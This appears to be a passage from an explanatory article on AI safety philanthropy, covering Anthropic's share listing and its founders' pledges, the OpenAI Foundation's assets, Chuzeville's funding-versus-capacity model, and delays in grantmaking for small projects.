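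Most of the Anthropic shares can't yet be sold. Existing holders generally have to wait up to 180 days, and the founders up to 365, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion. Giving away 80% of that would provide about $1.5 billion before tax, not far below the bulletin's total for the whole field in 2026. They have not said they will give it soon, or to AI safety. OpenAI may list its shares, in 2027 at the earliest.

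### How fast donors will give

In July, Berger discussed Ransohoff's estimate with Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy, and Asterisk published the transcript as *What should we do about all this AI money?* Berger found her figures reasonable as orders of magnitude but thought the range of outcomes was much wider than a single number can show. He didn't think a 10% payout was "a crazy assumption", because these donors might spend faster than earlier ones.

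Reich thought the estimate could be far too high. In earlier waves of new wealth, he said, even rich people gave only about 1% or 1.5% a year. Applied to all $370 billion, a rate of 1.5% would produce $5.6 billion a year instead of $37 billion. His comparison applies better to the Anthropic founders than to the OpenAI Foundation, whose shares already belong to a charity. Berger expected the foundation eventually to become subject to the usual 5% payout rule for private foundations, which would require about $11 billion a year. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, a minimum that is less than half a percent of its assets.

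The two also disagreed about donor-advised funds, accounts in which donors can get a tax deduction immediately and choose a charity later. Reich feared that new millionaires would leave their money in them. Berger answered that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich replied that some accounts could still pay out nothing for decades. Reich also argued for faster giving, saying that people who expect advanced AI to bring great danger soon, followed by abundance, should want to spend most of their money before it arrives.

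### Chuzeville's model of money and capacity

Neither Ransohoff nor Berger estimated how much of the money AI safety organisations could use. Pierre Chuzeville attempted this in July in *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that summarises a scenario model. He narrows the total in stages. He starts with the assets, then works out how much their owners can turn into cash, how much of that they pay out in a year, and how much of the payout goes to AI safety:

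F = A × l × p × s

A is the value of the assets, l the share that is liquid, p the yearly payout rate and s the share that goes to AI safety. The last stage compares F with K, the amount the field can responsibly spend that year, and adds any excess of F over K to a backlog.

The headline result uses two sources of money, and both become available mainly in 2028.

| | Anthropic founders | OpenAI Foundation |
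|---|---|---|
| Assets | $78.3 billion | $221.5 billion |
| Money for AI safety each year from 2028 | $3.68 billion | $3.17 billion |
| Yearly money as a share of assets | 4.7% | 1.4% |

Together they would provide $6.84 billion in 2028, up from $0.41 billion in 2027, and roughly the same amount each year until 2035. That would be about 18% of the $37 billion a year that Ransohoff expected for all causes.

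The field could use only $0.92 billion in 2028. Its capacity would catch up with the available money in 2033 and reach $14.86 billion in 2035, more than twice the supply. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent between 2028 and 2032. Chuzeville suggests that donors could hold this money, release it in stages or spend it on building capacity.

The bottom row of the table shows how much depends on donors' preferences. If all the assets were liquid and the payout rate were 10%, the founders would have to give 47% of their donations to AI safety and the OpenAI Foundation 14%. A founder who cares mainly about global health would give much less. The foundation's priorities also include curing diseases and supporting civil society.

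A large fall in share prices would shrink the 2028 surplus but not eliminate it. Replacing the founders' $78.3 billion with the $112 billion implied by the offer price raises the yearly total to about $8.4 billion. If both companies then lost half their value, the total would be $4.2 billion, still more than four times the field's estimated capacity. The payout rate could have a greater effect. If the model assumes a rate of about 10%, as Ransohoff does, the 1.5% that Reich described would reduce the $6.84 billion to about $1 billion, leaving almost no surplus.

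The forecast depends equally on its estimate that capacity will grow 49% a year, from $0.92 billion in 2028 to $14.86 billion in 2035. A field short of managers and grantmakers might grow more slowly, and the backlog would then last longer.

Chuzeville called the model a scenario, not a forecast, and asked people to criticise it. The $20 billion figure rests on one person's assumptions and has had little visible outside scrutiny. A copy of the post from the day it appeared shows a score of −1 and no comments.

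### The $0.22 billion starting point

Chuzeville estimated that AI safety received $220 million in 2025. The bulletin's figures for that year add up to about $550 million, two and a half times as much, and Coefficient's $351 million alone is well above his total for the whole field.

The difference is probably due mainly to scope, since double counting is too small to explain it. Chuzeville counted "strict" AI safety. The bulletin's compiler included $85 million from a Coefficient fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks, and Macroscopic's AI work covers subjects such as the welfare of AI systems. A count of technical research alone would be much closer to Chuzeville's figure. Coefficient's technical AI safety team granted just over $140 million in 2025.

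The forecast depends heavily on the baseline. The model puts capacity in 2028 at 4.2 times spending in 2025, which would be $2.3 billion with a baseline of $0.55 billion. If capacity then grew by 49% a year and the new money stayed at $6.84 billion, the backlog would be about $10 billion and would stop growing by 2031. However, a broader definition should also increase how much new money counts as AI safety, which could restore most of the surplus.

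Coefficient's plans conflict more directly with the model. It expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than the model's estimate of what the entire field can use in 2028. Some of those commitments run for several years, and some may fall outside the strict definition. Even so, either that estimate is too low or Coefficient is paying for work that Chuzeville wouldn't count as responsible spending.

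The model's headline result also leaves out some money, including gifts from Anthropic's employees and from existing funders, and in this respect it understates the surplus. If Moskovitz and others keep giving at their 2026 rate, they could fill the field's modelled capacity before any new money arrives.

### Projects that could still go short

Coefficient expected to keep turning down many good proposals even as its giving grew, and said staff time was the main limit on its impact. The bulletin's November edition lists about 140 full-time-equivalent staff at the funders in its table, or about $13 million of expected 2026 giving per person. The OpenAI Foundation has three publicly named people working on AI resilience, or about $83 million per person.

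Funders can quickly give away more money by hiring more staff. Coefficient's technical team tripled in size over about a year, and its giving rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient and so was judging his own organisation's work, thought the grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If he is right, good projects had been waiting for someone to evaluate them. The growth also suggests that capacity can expand faster than Chuzeville assumed.

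Coefficient has also sped up its grantmaking. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In one case, staff approved $10 million for a mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation.

Other funders had more money than expected in 2026 but struggled to distribute it on time. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63 million in its main round, compared with its estimate of $14–28 million. The head of the organisation that runs the fund's process acknowledged delays and said some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go forward. Lightcone Commons expected its first round to reach about $45 million, up from an initial estimate of $15–25 million. Its recommendations were due around 23 October, but it had published no results by 1 November.

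Individuals and small projects may have had the most trouble getting funding. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year. Its public database lists 20 for 2025 and 13 for 2026, though more may be added later. BlueDot has replaced some of this support. By November it had made 1,276 grants totaling $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each. It took 5 to 12 days on average to decide on most types of application.

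Grantmaking.ai, a new project under Manifund, received 581 applications and divided $1 million among 33 of them, an average of about $30,300 each. Reviewers had endorsed 91 applications. If all 33 funded projects were among those 91 and the other 58 needed the same average amount, the round fell about $1.76 million short. Some of the 58 may have found money elsewhere, since Lightcone Commons also imports applications from grantmaking.ai. The gap is tiny beside the bulletin's totals, but it existed in the same year that those totals passed $1.8 billion.

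### Work that AI company money may not reach

New donors could also avoid funding some kinds of work. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted that little of this money would reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. People who made their fortunes at an AI company may sincerely disagree with such groups, or may not want to fund campaigns against their employer. They would probably prefer to fund technical research and tests that companies can use in their own safety policies.

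Some organisations refuse money from AI companies or people who work at them. The model-testing group METR doesn't accept donations from AI companies or their executives, because it wants to remain impartial and be seen as impartial. The Astralis Foundation refuses gifts from major AI companies and their employees. Such policies protect a watchdog's credibility, but watchdogs that adopt them could still need donors from outside the industry even when the field is rich. They could benefit indirectly if the new money pays for other groups and frees existing donors to support them.

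Political work is a partial exception to the expected abundance of money. Anthropic's new fund will not pay for political donations or lobbying, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropic ger bort fem procent*. But Anthropic had already given $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation, and its employees can donate to campaigns directly. Political money may therefore be plentiful for groups that seek regulation Anthropic supports but not for groups that want to stop its work.

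### Pledges and share prices

The founders' pledges are not legally binding. Transformer notes that the Giving What We Can pledge, which several people at Anthropic have signed, isn't either. David Callahan, editor of the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy and have too many options. He still expected Anthropic's founders to keep their promises eventually. Late donations would fulfil their pledges but wouldn't help an organisation that needed money in 2027.

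The value of the pledges changes with the market. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic could be worth $2 trillion, but by early November some were considering $1.1 trillion. On the first day of trading, the founders' pledge was worth about $150 billion at the opening price and $131 billion at the close. That $19 billion drop is about ten times the total funding the bulletin forecasts for the field in 2026.

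A lasting fall in AI share prices would be especially awkward for organisations that monitor AI companies. TNW observes that their budgets would shrink too, perhaps just when the industry needed more scrutiny. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio thinks a crash at Anthropic wouldn't force recipients to return grants, as the FTX bankruptcy did, because Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately. But an organisation that had doubled its staff in expectation of the next gift would still have to find money for salaries.
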